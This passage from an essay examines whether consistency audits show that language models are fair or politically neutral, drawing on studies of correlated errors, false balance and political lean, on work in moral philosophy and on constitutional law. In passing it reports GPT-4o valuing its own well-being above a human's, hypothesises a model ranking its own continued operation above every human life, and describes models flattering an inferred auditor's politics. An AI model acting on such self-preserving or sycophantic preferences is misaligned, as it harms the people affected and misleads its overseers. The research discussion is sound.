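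*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each trial, the model was asked a graduate-level science question 50 times. It gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of trials, and in 48 percent of those trials the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Newer models get many more such questions right, so the 48 percent figure is out of date, but an auditor still can't infer from a model's consistency that it is one of the more accurate ones.

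Consulting a second model helps catch consistent errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong, and adding information from another model improved their detector. Other studies found that models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large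 Language Models* (2025), more accurate models are more likely to share their errors.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and counted only errors that the second model also repeated every time. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often choose the same one. Still, an auditor who checks one company's model against another's should expect them to share some misconceptions.

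### False balance

A model can also mislead people by giving rival claims equal treatment when the evidence is lopsided. In American politics, the claim that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950 is associated with the left. Temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases support it, and changes in the sun's output can't account for the trend. The claim that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing is associated with the right. Most studies support it. Some landlords respond to a cap by selling their flats or converting them to other uses. The size of the effect depends on the law, and the evidence is weaker than the evidence for human-caused warming, but it clearly favours one side.

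Suppose a user asks a model whether each claim is true, and both times the model gives two arguments for and two against, in the same tone, and concludes that experts disagree. Comparing each claim with its denial shows equal treatment, and so does comparing the left-coded claim with the right-coded one. But the user will come away thinking that the cause of global warming is an open question and that studies of rent control are evenly split.

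This is false balance, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call "both-sidesism" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They warn that presenting opposing views equally can mislead users about how credible the weaker view is. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a model might have to include worse information to stay neutral.

Measuring the model's net lean would not expose the problem. Its answers understate the case for a left-coded claim on climate change and a right-coded claim on rent control, so its net lean across the two topics could be zero.

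Whether balance misleads the user also depends on the request. A student preparing for a debate may want the best case that rent control does not reduce supply, and knows that the result will be one-sided. A model can put equal effort into that essay and the opposite one without suggesting that the evidence for them is equally good. If the student asks which side is right, equal effort is no longer enough. Anthropic's Paired Prompts test contains both kinds of request.

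A model can reject false balance without endorsing a policy. Someone can accept that rent control reduces supply and still support it because it lets existing tenants stay in their homes.

### Equal standards and unequal verdicts

A defender of consistency could reply that a model should apply the same standard of proof to every claim, not reach the same verdict. A court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt convicts some defendants and acquits others without applying a double standard. Similarly, a model could call a claim established only when the evidence makes it at least 90 percent likely. It could then use the same rule to affirm that humans are warming the planet and to reject the denial.

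This is a better account of consistency about facts, but harder to audit. A model's verdict on a claim depends on both the standard it applies and the strength of the evidence, and the auditor sees only the verdict. If a model states the climate claim flatly but adds several caveats to the claim about rent control, it might be applying a stricter standard to right-coded claims. Or it might be applying the same standard to both and reasonably treating the evidence on rent control as weaker. To tell which, the auditor has to judge the evidence too.

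People who share a standard of proof can disagree about whether the evidence meets it. Suppose two readers start with even odds on a claim and require 90 percent confidence to accept it. They read three independent studies that support it. Both think a study would support the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true. The first thinks a study would support it 20 percent of the time if it were false. The second suspects that researchers favour the conclusion, and puts this last figure at 50 percent.

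By Bayes' rule, each study multiplies the first reader's odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the second reader's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After three studies, the first reader is about 98 percent confident (odds of 64 to 1) and calls the claim established, while the second is about 80 percent confident (4.1 to 1) and calls it open. Neither has reasoned badly or applied a double standard. They disagree about how far to trust researchers. An auditor has to take a position on that disagreement to say which verdict a model should have reached.

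Asking the public whether a source applies the same standard to both sides may not help. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites polling about the BBC in which 41 percent of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right and 9 percent thought it leaned left. Among right-wing respondents, 50 percent thought it leaned left and 14 percent thought it leaned right.

A swap test can isolate how much a model's standard depends on who is speaking. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites evidence that AI assistants on social platforms rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. The assistants may be stricter with Republicans, or the posts they checked may have been less accurate. Showing a model the same post under different authors' names would test the first explanation.

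AlDahoul and Zaki ran such a test for occupation by attributing the same claim to people in different jobs, such as a line cook and an accountant. None of the seven commercial models responded with more doubt when the person had a lower-status job. One open training recipe did make models respond with more doubt to people in these jobs, but by less than a percentage point.

All seven commercial models trusted a poster less if fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. This seems sensible, because a record of false posts is evidence about the next one. But if the earlier ratings were politically slanted, a model that relied on them would pass the slant on. Swapping authors also can't reveal whether a model is stricter with right-coded claims regardless of who makes them.

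To test for that, auditors need claims from both sides with answers they can look up. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected results from leading economics and finance journals. They picked out 878 in which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different effects and the published result matched one side. On average, 20 models predicted the result correctly 70.3 percent of the time when it favoured the interventionist side and 59.8 percent when it favoured the market side. The gap barely shrank, to 69.0 against 59.5 percent, when the researchers matched the questions by topic and difficulty. Of the 20 models, 17 did better on the interventionist side, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the market side.

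These figures don't prove that the models apply a double standard. The published result favoured intervention in 57.7 percent of the 878 cases, and when the models picked a side, they picked intervention 59.5 percent of the time. An unsure model that favours the more common answer will be right more often when that answer is correct, much as different base rates gave COMPAS different error rates. Matching the questions afterwards doesn't remove this effect, because the models' guesses stay the same. Someone who thinks that economics journals prefer to publish interventionist findings would also reject the published results as an answer key.

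### Truthfulness training and political lean

If the evidence favours one side more often than the other, training a model to be truthful could change its politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for this effect in the reward models that rate answers during training. They trained three sizes of a small open model to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. The reward models then rated 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher ratings on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

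Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the collections, but they found very little and removed it before training, and the lean still appeared. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that looked only at short runs of words reproduced the lean on just one of the four collections, and they left the cause open.

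The experiment is weak evidence that the truth favours the left. Many of the paired statements express policy preferences, which facts can't show to be true or false. The pattern across topics also doesn't fit well with the idea that knowing more facts caused the lean, because climate change should then show one of the largest leans to the left. Adding up the coefficients in the analysis gives a lean to the left of about 0.23 on the reward scale for labour unions but only 0.07 for climate change, and a lean to the right of 0.15 for the death penalty.

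Later work found a similar lean in finished models and suggested other causes. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular election quiz, and found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) found a lean in most of the seven commercial models it tested and reported that fine-tuning generally increased it. It attributes the lean to the training text, the people who rate answers, the emphasis on care and fairness in academic ethics, and training to avoid harmful output. None of these explanations requires left-wing positions to be more accurate, but the evidence for them comes partly from asking the models to explain themselves, which the researchers admit is unreliable.

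Neuman and colleagues also object to calling every political lean a bias, because people can reasonably weigh principles differently. Hagendorff argues that honest, harmless models will lean left. That argument combines a factual claim with a claim about values, and only the factual claim is a matter of accuracy.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gives a further reason to doubt that models lean left simply because they know the facts. The models that leaned furthest left by default also tended to move furthest right when the person asking was a conservative Republican (a correlation of 0.80). Answers that reflected only the facts should not change with who is asking.

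In Lee and colleagues' economics test, the gap between the two sides averaged 14.2 points for open-source models and 8.5 for closed-source ones, which were also more accurate overall. This suggests that some of the lean on economics consists of mistakes that better models make less often. A model that gave false balance on climate change would have to move towards the left-coded claim to become more accurate. US federal agencies now require their suppliers' models to be "truth-seeking". To meet that requirement, a developer may have to correct its models in opposite political directions on different topics.

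## Consistent values that are morally wrong

A model can also get its facts right, treat everyone alike and still wrong them. In Fleisher's first example, a college's admissions software recommends rejecting every applicant. Similar applicants get the same result because all applicants do, but those who would have done well at college can reasonably complain. In the second, a tool gives similar defendants similar risk scores, and then its makers raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar defendants still get similar scores, but they all now look more dangerous than they are.

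Anyone can produce more cases like these by taking a procedure that treats similar people similarly and making it worse for everyone by the same amount.

### Comparative and non-comparative wrongs

Fleisher's method works because a consistency condition measures only how differently two people are treated. Suppose a tool gives one defendant a 10 percent chance of reoffending and another a 30 percent chance, and its makers add 25 points to each score. The scores become 35 and 55 percent, still 20 points apart. If a judge detains everyone above 50 percent, the second defendant goes to jail because of the adjustment, even though the tool is as consistent as before.

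A tool that reversed all its decisions would be just as consistent. If two applicants have chances p and q of admission, the gap in their treatment is |p − q|. Replacing these chances with 1 − p and 1 − q leaves the gap unchanged, because |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| = |p − q|. So if an admissions lottery that favours the strongest applicants satisfies individual fairness, so does the reversed lottery, which gives them the worst chances. In the earlier example with criminal records, a tool that labelled everyone with a short record high-risk would pass the swap test as easily as one that labelled everyone with a long record high-risk. The tool that labelled short records high-risk would mislabel 80 percent of the law-abiding people in group A and 95 percent of those in group B.

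The people in these cases have non-comparative complaints, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed in *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). If a court knowingly convicts an innocent man, his complaint does not depend on whether the court convicts or acquits other innocent defendants.

Most group fairness criteria are comparative as well. Software that rejects every applicant selects the same share of each group (none) and has the same error rates in each. Calibration is an exception because it compares scores with what people go on to do. A calibration check would expose the tool that exaggerates everyone's risk, but only after someone had collected the outcomes.

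A defender of consistency could accept that these people were wronged but deny that they were treated unfairly. Fleisher finds this unconvincing. John Rawls's influential view is that justice is fairness, which makes the two hard to separate. Many philosophers also think that fairness requires treating people in ways that can be justified to them. And we would not correct a rejected applicant who called the software unfair. The defence is stronger for a bias audit, though, than for fairness in general. "Bias" suggests a favoured side, and software that rejects everyone favours nobody. An auditor can therefore call the software unbiased, as long as nobody takes that to mean that its decisions are acceptable.

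### Hare's fanatic and Street's Caligula

Fleisher's examples rely on our judgement that the applicants and defendants were wronged. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, could make such a judgement correct. Some philosophers have hoped to derive much of morality from consistency across all of a person's values, which is more demanding than consistency within a single decision procedure. If they were right, bad values would always contain a hidden inconsistency, and a thorough enough audit could find it.

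R. M. Hare made the best-known attempt to rule out immoral principles by testing their consistency, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He argued that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes one about a case must make the same judgement about every case with the same general features, whoever is in it. In a version of his example, Anna owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. Ben wants to say that he ought to have Anna jailed, but then he must accept that Carl ought to have him jailed, which he is unwilling to do. Hare's argument is like a swap test for principles, in which people trade places and the judgement has to stay the same.

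Hare's argument from consistency fails against someone who is willing to suffer under his own principle. Hare imagined telling a Nazi that both the Nazi and his wife were the children of Jews. Most Nazis would presumably look for a reason to exempt themselves, but a true fanatic could answer that he and his family should go to the camps too. His principle is monstrous, but he applies it consistently, even to himself. Hare admitted that he could not persuade such a person by appealing to consistency, and took some comfort in the thought that such fanatics are rare.

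In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to answer the fanatic. He argued that anyone who fully grasps what a victim would suffer will come to want, just as strongly as the victim, not to suffer it in the victim's place. A fanatic who thought clearly would have to weigh those wishes against his ideal, and could keep the ideal only if he wanted it more than all his victims together wanted to live. Hare accepted that such a fanatic should get his way, but did not expect to encounter one. This reply needs more than consistency, because the fanatic could understand his victims perfectly and still deny that the right thing to do depends on adding up what people want.

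Hare's argument is even less effective against a language model. It works on Ben because he has debts of his own. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gives creditors and debtors the same rule, but a chatbot that recommends jail for debtors has no debts, so it would lose nothing by trading places with them.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the ideally coherent Caligula, a character she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his aims don't conflict, and he sees everything that follows from them. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone values, say he is making a mistake. Street disagrees because she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values together with the facts. On her view, this Caligula has good reason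 to torture people. She adds that he is much stranger than he first appears, because real people who enjoy cruelty nearly always care about other things too, and some of those conflict with the cruelty. Her view also allows everyone else to have excellent reasons, based on their own values, to stop him.

Caligula is consistent, but he is morally wrong if the realists are right. If Street is right, he makes no mistake, but we would still not want him to decide asylum claims. On either view, an auditor cannot infer that a model's values are safe to rely on from their consistency alone.

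### Reflective equilibrium

A more promising way to defend consistency is to require coherence among many more beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the everyday version, in which people test a moral judgement by checking whether it fits their beliefs about similar cases and their broader moral and factual beliefs. Rawls turned this into a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with considered judgements, which we hold confidently and formed while calm and without a stake in the answer. We then look for principles that would explain them. Suppose someone believes that lying is always wrong, but also that a family hiding refugees was right to lie to the police. They have to revise one of these beliefs, usually the one that seems less certain on reflection. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which judgements and principles fit together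 and need no further revision.

*Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, 2010) argues that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with unreasonable views. It imagines a person whose considered judgements include the claim that we are morally required to kill people at random now and then. He is calm and confident and has nothing to gain. He finds principles that fit this judgement and adjusts his other beliefs until they all cohere. We could exclude him by requiring people to start from reasonable judgements. But then much of the justification for a good result would come from those starting judgements, so coherence could not fully explain why the result is justified.

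One reply is that the imagined killer hasn't considered enough. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels did much to develop, a person must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and relevant facts about psychology and society. The killer would need to explain why a random death is required when he presumably thinks most other killings are wrong. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* also rules out considered judgements that rest on a factual error. This would work against many real prejudices. A man who wants to deny women the vote because he thinks they can't follow an argument no longer has that reason once he learns that they can. It doesn't work on someone like Caligula, whose values by definition never depended on a false belief.

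Other defenders would put fewer restrictions on the starting point. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that our intuitions "are simply opinions", that our philosophical theories are opinions too, and that the aim is to bring them all into equilibrium. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that it is better to let suspect judgements in and correct them later than to exclude them at the start. That is plausible for someone with one bad judgement among many good ones, because the bad one will fit poorly with the rest. But if most of a person's judgements are bad, the one that fits poorly may be the only good one left.

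One reply to Kelly and McGrath is that they rely on a considered judgement of their own. They find it obvious on reflection that random killing isn't required, but they don't prove it from premises that the killer would accept. T. M. Scanlon has argued that the apparent alternatives to reflective equilibrium are illusory, because anyone who evaluates a moral view must at some point rely on what seems right after careful thought. Fleisher similarly accepts that moral theories can't do without intuitions, even though intuitions may be biased.

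I find this convincing as a defence of the method, but it doesn't support the claim that consistency is sufficient. If critics can judge the killer only by their own considered judgements, they are comparing his values with theirs, not just checking whether his are consistent with each other. An auditor would have to do the same to find out whether a model's values are acceptable.

Even a thorough coherentist, who thinks beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, should not treat a bias audit as sufficient. An audit covers only a model's responses to several hundred or a few thousand pairs of prompts, while wide reflective equilibrium covers everything a person believes, as well as the best arguments on the other side.

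### Orderly preferences in language models

Researchers looking for coherent values in language models have found some disturbing ones. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. A model's "preferences" here are just patterns in these choices.

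They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model tends to choose it. Because the choices vary, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model's chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 point apart and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the model should choose the better one 84 percent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

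Larger models were more coherent and had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

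To compare the value of different people's lives, they varied the number of lives saved and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

If two groups have the same a, N lives in the first are worth M lives in the second when N/M = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

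If these figures are right, a model's preferences can be extremely coherent and still be objectionable. But coherence in this sense differs from the self-consistency that a bias audit tests. Anyone who thinks nationality should not affect the value of a life would treat rescues in Japan and the United States as equivalent, and by that standard GPT-4o's choices would fail a swap test. So these results are evidence against trusting values because they are coherent, but they don't show that a model could pass every reasonable swap test and still have terrible values.

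A model that was equally callous towards everyone could pass a self-consistency audit. Suppose it valued all human lives equally but ranked every one of them below its own continued operation. Swapping nationalities, religions or parties would not reveal this. The consistency training by Phan and colleagues moved a model's exchange rates between lives closer to equality, but equal rates would not rule out callousness, because the rate between two lives is 1 to 1 whether the model values both highly or hardly at all. To detect a callous model, an auditor has to compare lives with something else, such as money or the model's own survival, and decide how much a life should be worth.

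### How much the results depend on the question

The exchange rates depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

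Other models also choose neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends, and found that between 48.2 and 100 percent of their stated preferences were neutral.

The forced choice can't be the whole explanation, though. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no preference between two outcomes often picks the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it labels. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, so indifference alone should not produce a ranking of countries. GPT-4o seems to have favored some countries over others, but only when it had to choose. An employer who sincerely rates two candidates as equal but always hires the man has a similar tendency, and women have good reason to care about it. But "No preference" may just be the answer that developers have trained models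 to give about the value of human lives. Neither format shows which answer would guide the model in a real decision.

The original question is also ambiguous. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, given two observations, but is not told that saving the people in one option means letting the people in the other die. It could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news, and its choice might reflect both what each implies about the world and the value of the lives.

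Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results were robust by translating the questions, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But a particular exchange rate can change greatly even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes, from kayaks to asteroid strikes, is high. The rate depends exponentially on the gap in utility, so halving the gap behind a rate of 10 to 1 lowers the rate to about 3 to 1.

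Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found this combination of a stable order and unstable rates in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. Because these are ratios of utilities rather than numbers of lives, this factor can't be applied directly to GPT-4o's 10 to 1. The setting sometimes changed the order too. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none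 in the other settings.

This is a problem for auditors who check stability only by rewording prompts. In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10 percent of the comparisons, and changing the writing task did in 37 percent. A model's values could look stable in such an audit and still change when someone uses it to write a Reddit post.

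Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences affect anything besides answers to questionnaires. They first confirmed that seven newer models have coherent preferences, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition. They were told that if an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Model judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could do better work when a prompt gave them reason to.

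A model that ranks Japanese lives above American ones will probably not write worse essays when the prize would save Americans. That is reassuring about hidden motives but less so about bias, because people worry more about a chatbot's advice than about the quality of its essays. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. A ranking that never affects the quality of a translation could still affect the answer a user gets when asking which disaster appeal to support.

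Even if every troubling exchange rate turned out to be an artefact of the questions, developers could still build a model with coherent and terrible values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make the choices that a simulated panel of American citizens would make. Its agreement with the panel on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The training needs only a list of choices to imitate, so developers could as easily train a model to imitate a tyrant's choices.

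## Whether consistency is politically neutral

A consistency test can pass a model with false beliefs or terrible values. Its defenders could accept this to keep the test neutral, since an auditor who judged the model's beliefs or values directly would have to decide which ones are right. But people mean several things by "neutral", and a consistency test fits some of those meanings better than others.

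### Neutral aims, effects and reasons

Political philosophers have long debated whether a government should be neutral between its citizens' views of how to live. For John Rawls, this can mean neutral aims, where the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine, such as a religion, over another. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defined neutrality by its effects. On his main definition, a neutral party helps or hinders each side equally, and acts as it does because the effect is equal. A policy can also have a neutral justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another.

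Suppose a city holds its elections on Saturdays because most people are off work. The city doesn't intend to hinder anyone, and its reason doesn't favour any religion, but observant Jews will find it harder to vote. The policy has a neutral aim and justification but not neutral effects. Rawls thought neutral effects were impracticable, because almost any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

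Auditors can easily have a neutral aim, since they may only want to find double standards. But that aim is hard to prove, and it doesn't guarantee a neutral audit, because a well-meaning auditor can still choose unbalanced pairs of test cases.

A consistency test cannot have neutral effects either. If a model favours the left, making it consistent helps the right. Even a perfectly consistent model affects political competition. Suppose one party employs 90 speechwriters and its rival 10, and a chatbot gives each party the equivalent of 100 more. The chatbot has helped both equally, but the larger party's advantage has shrunk from 9:1 to less than 2:1. If the chatbot refused to write speeches for either party, the advantage would stay at 9:1. Both policies are consistent, but the parties have reason to prefer different ones.

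A neutral justification is more promising, because an auditor can explain the test to either side without calling its politics mistaken. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* points out that a neutrality principle based on values such as equality or autonomy can't require neutrality about all values. Someone who thinks the state should promote the one true religion has no reason to want a chatbot that treats every religion alike. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* calls neutrality between Christians and Jews a matter of basic justice. That appeals to a value most people share, which is enough for many political purposes. A consistency test can therefore be neutral between people who already accept equal treatment and agree about which cases are equal.

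### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full political neutrality is impossible for an AI model. The idea of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. The centre is also a political position, so moving a model there doesn't make it neutral. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and its intent is hidden. Technical obstacles such as slanted training data and human raters' own opinions also stand in the way. Because a model's responses vary, one that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

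These arguments don't count equally against a consistency test. The test compares the model with itself, so it doesn't need a neutral point on the political spectrum. The argument about silence is more damaging, because a model that refuses requests from both sides passes the test. Hidden intent matters less for an audit of responses than for a rule about developers' motives.

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

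| Level | Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information |
| One response | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Can frustrate or confuse the user |
| One response | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One response | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
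| One model | Uniform neutrality | Responding consistently across users and political topics | Leaves less room for personalisation |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own views | Can reinforce users' biases |
| One model | System transparency | Publishing the model's known biases | Doesn't remove them |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Offering models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers |

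Uniform neutrality is the closest to self-consistency. Fisher and colleagues define it as

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

where M is the model, x is a prompt, and K and L are two sets of background information, such as the user's location. If someone asks where to register to vote, the model should give an informative answer whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state. They add that a model asked how it feels about Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Obama.

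The formula covers only the voting example, where the prompt stays the same and the user's location changes. In the Trump and Obama example, the prompt itself changes, and nothing in the formula shows that the two deserve similar sentiment. Someone who thinks one was a much better president would call that requirement a bias in favour of the other. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a uniformly neutral model can still give biased individual responses. Their experiment sorted single responses by the approximation each one used, so it doesn't show how uniformly neutral the models were.

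### Wechsler's neutral principles

American lawyers had a similar argument about whether judges can be neutral by applying their principles consistently. Wechsler (1959), in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, complained that many people praised or condemned court rulings according to who won. Anyone who approves of a ruling just because a labour union won has to accept that someone with opposite sympathies may condemn it just as properly. He argued that judges should instead rest each decision on a principle they would also apply in other cases, "preferably those involving an opposing interest", which is close to the idea behind mirrored pairs.

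Wechsler gave several examples of people who failed this test. New England challenged a trade embargo on the same constitutional ground that the South later used against New England's protective tariff. Thomas Jefferson opposed a national bank because he read federal powers narrowly, then read them broadly to buy Louisiana.

Wechsler's example of Benjamin Curtis shows how someone can look inconsistent without being so. As a Supreme Court justice, Curtis dissented from the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Five years later he argued that Abraham Lincoln's proclamation freeing slaves in the rebel states was unconstitutional. His Harvard class records described the two positions as seemingly opposed. Wechsler pointed out that a single view of federal power could explain both: Congress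 could ban slavery in a territory, but the president could not abolish it in a state whose law protected it. Someone who looked only at whether Curtis had helped the slaves would miss this, and an auditor who looks only at which party a response helped could likewise mistake a consistent model for an inconsistent one.

Wechsler then applied his test to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools. He approved of the result and expected it to improve American society, but he doubted that the court had justified it. The ruling might have depended on evidence that segregation harms Black children, but he asked what the witnesses were comparing segregated schools with. A child might do better in an integrated school that welcomed her and worse in one where white pupils were hostile. The ruling might instead have depended on segregation being unequal in principle,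 but he asked whether separating the sexes discriminates against women merely because they may resent it.

Wechsler thought that if facilities were equal, the real issue in segregation was freedom of association. Segregation denies association to people who want it, and integration imposes it on people who don't. He looked for a neutral principle that would favour the first group and admitted he had not yet found one.

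Charles Black (1960), in *The Lawfulness of the Segregation Decisions*, replied that the case was simple. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to disadvantage Black people because of their race, and segregation was a massive, deliberate disadvantage. As evidence, he cited the history of the South, which turned to segregation after losing first slavery and then the "Black Codes" that replaced it. White people had imposed segregation without asking Black people for consent, and had kept them from voting at about the same time. The "separate but equal" facilities were almost never equal. Southern courts had held that a white passenger put in a Black railway carriage could sue for the humiliation. Black thought that requiring judges to ignore what everyone knew about segregation would be "the most unneutral of principles".

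On this view, Wechsler's two groups were never in similar positions. A white parent who wanted to avoid Black pupils was defending a system that kept Black people in an inferior place, and a Black parent who wanted integration was trying to escape it. Black limited his claim to segregation laws in particular American states in the twentieth century, and did not claim that separating people by race must always be discriminatory.

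A school segregation law could have passed or failed a consistency test, depending on what the auditor changed. If the auditor changes only a child's race, the law fails, because it admits a white child to the white school and turns a Black child away. If the auditor changes the school as well, the law passes, because it also turns a white child away from the Black school. Virginia used the second comparison to defend its ban on interracial marriage, which punished both spouses alike. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

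In *Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems* (1971), Robert Bork found a different gap in Wechsler's argument. He agreed that judges must apply their principles neutrally but argued that they must also choose and define them neutrally. Otherwise they can pick a principle that reflects their own values and apply it consistently to everyone. His example was a court striking down a ban on contraceptives. The ban frustrates a couple who want to use them, but a pollution law also frustrates an electricity company that wants to save money. Unless the Constitution ranks these wishes, he argued, a judge has no principled way to prefer the couple's.

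Bork wanted judges to take their principles from the Constitution's text and history. He defended *Brown* on this basis, arguing that the Fourteenth Amendment guaranteed Black citizens some core of equality and that judges could not choose which racial inequalities to allow. But Black also appealed to the amendment's purpose, and the two men would have drawn different rules from it. Bork's solution therefore turns some of the disagreement into one about how to interpret history.

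Consistent application still leaves a judge with several rules to choose from:

| Rule | Segregated schools | Ban on interracial marriage | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state may not treat people differently by race | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The state must place the same restrictions on every race | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The state may not keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position | Forbidden | Forbidden | Usually allowed |

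A judge could apply any of these rules without exception. Wechsler's requirement usefully excludes a judge who switches between them to get the results he likes, but it can't show which rule to adopt, as Westen would expect. *Neutral Principles in the 1950’s* argues that Wechsler's generation relied on a sharp distinction between controversial values and an uncontroversial framework for debating them. Treating self-consistency as mere procedure depends on the same distinction, which fails when the two sides disagree about which cases are alike.

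### Anticlassification and antisubordination

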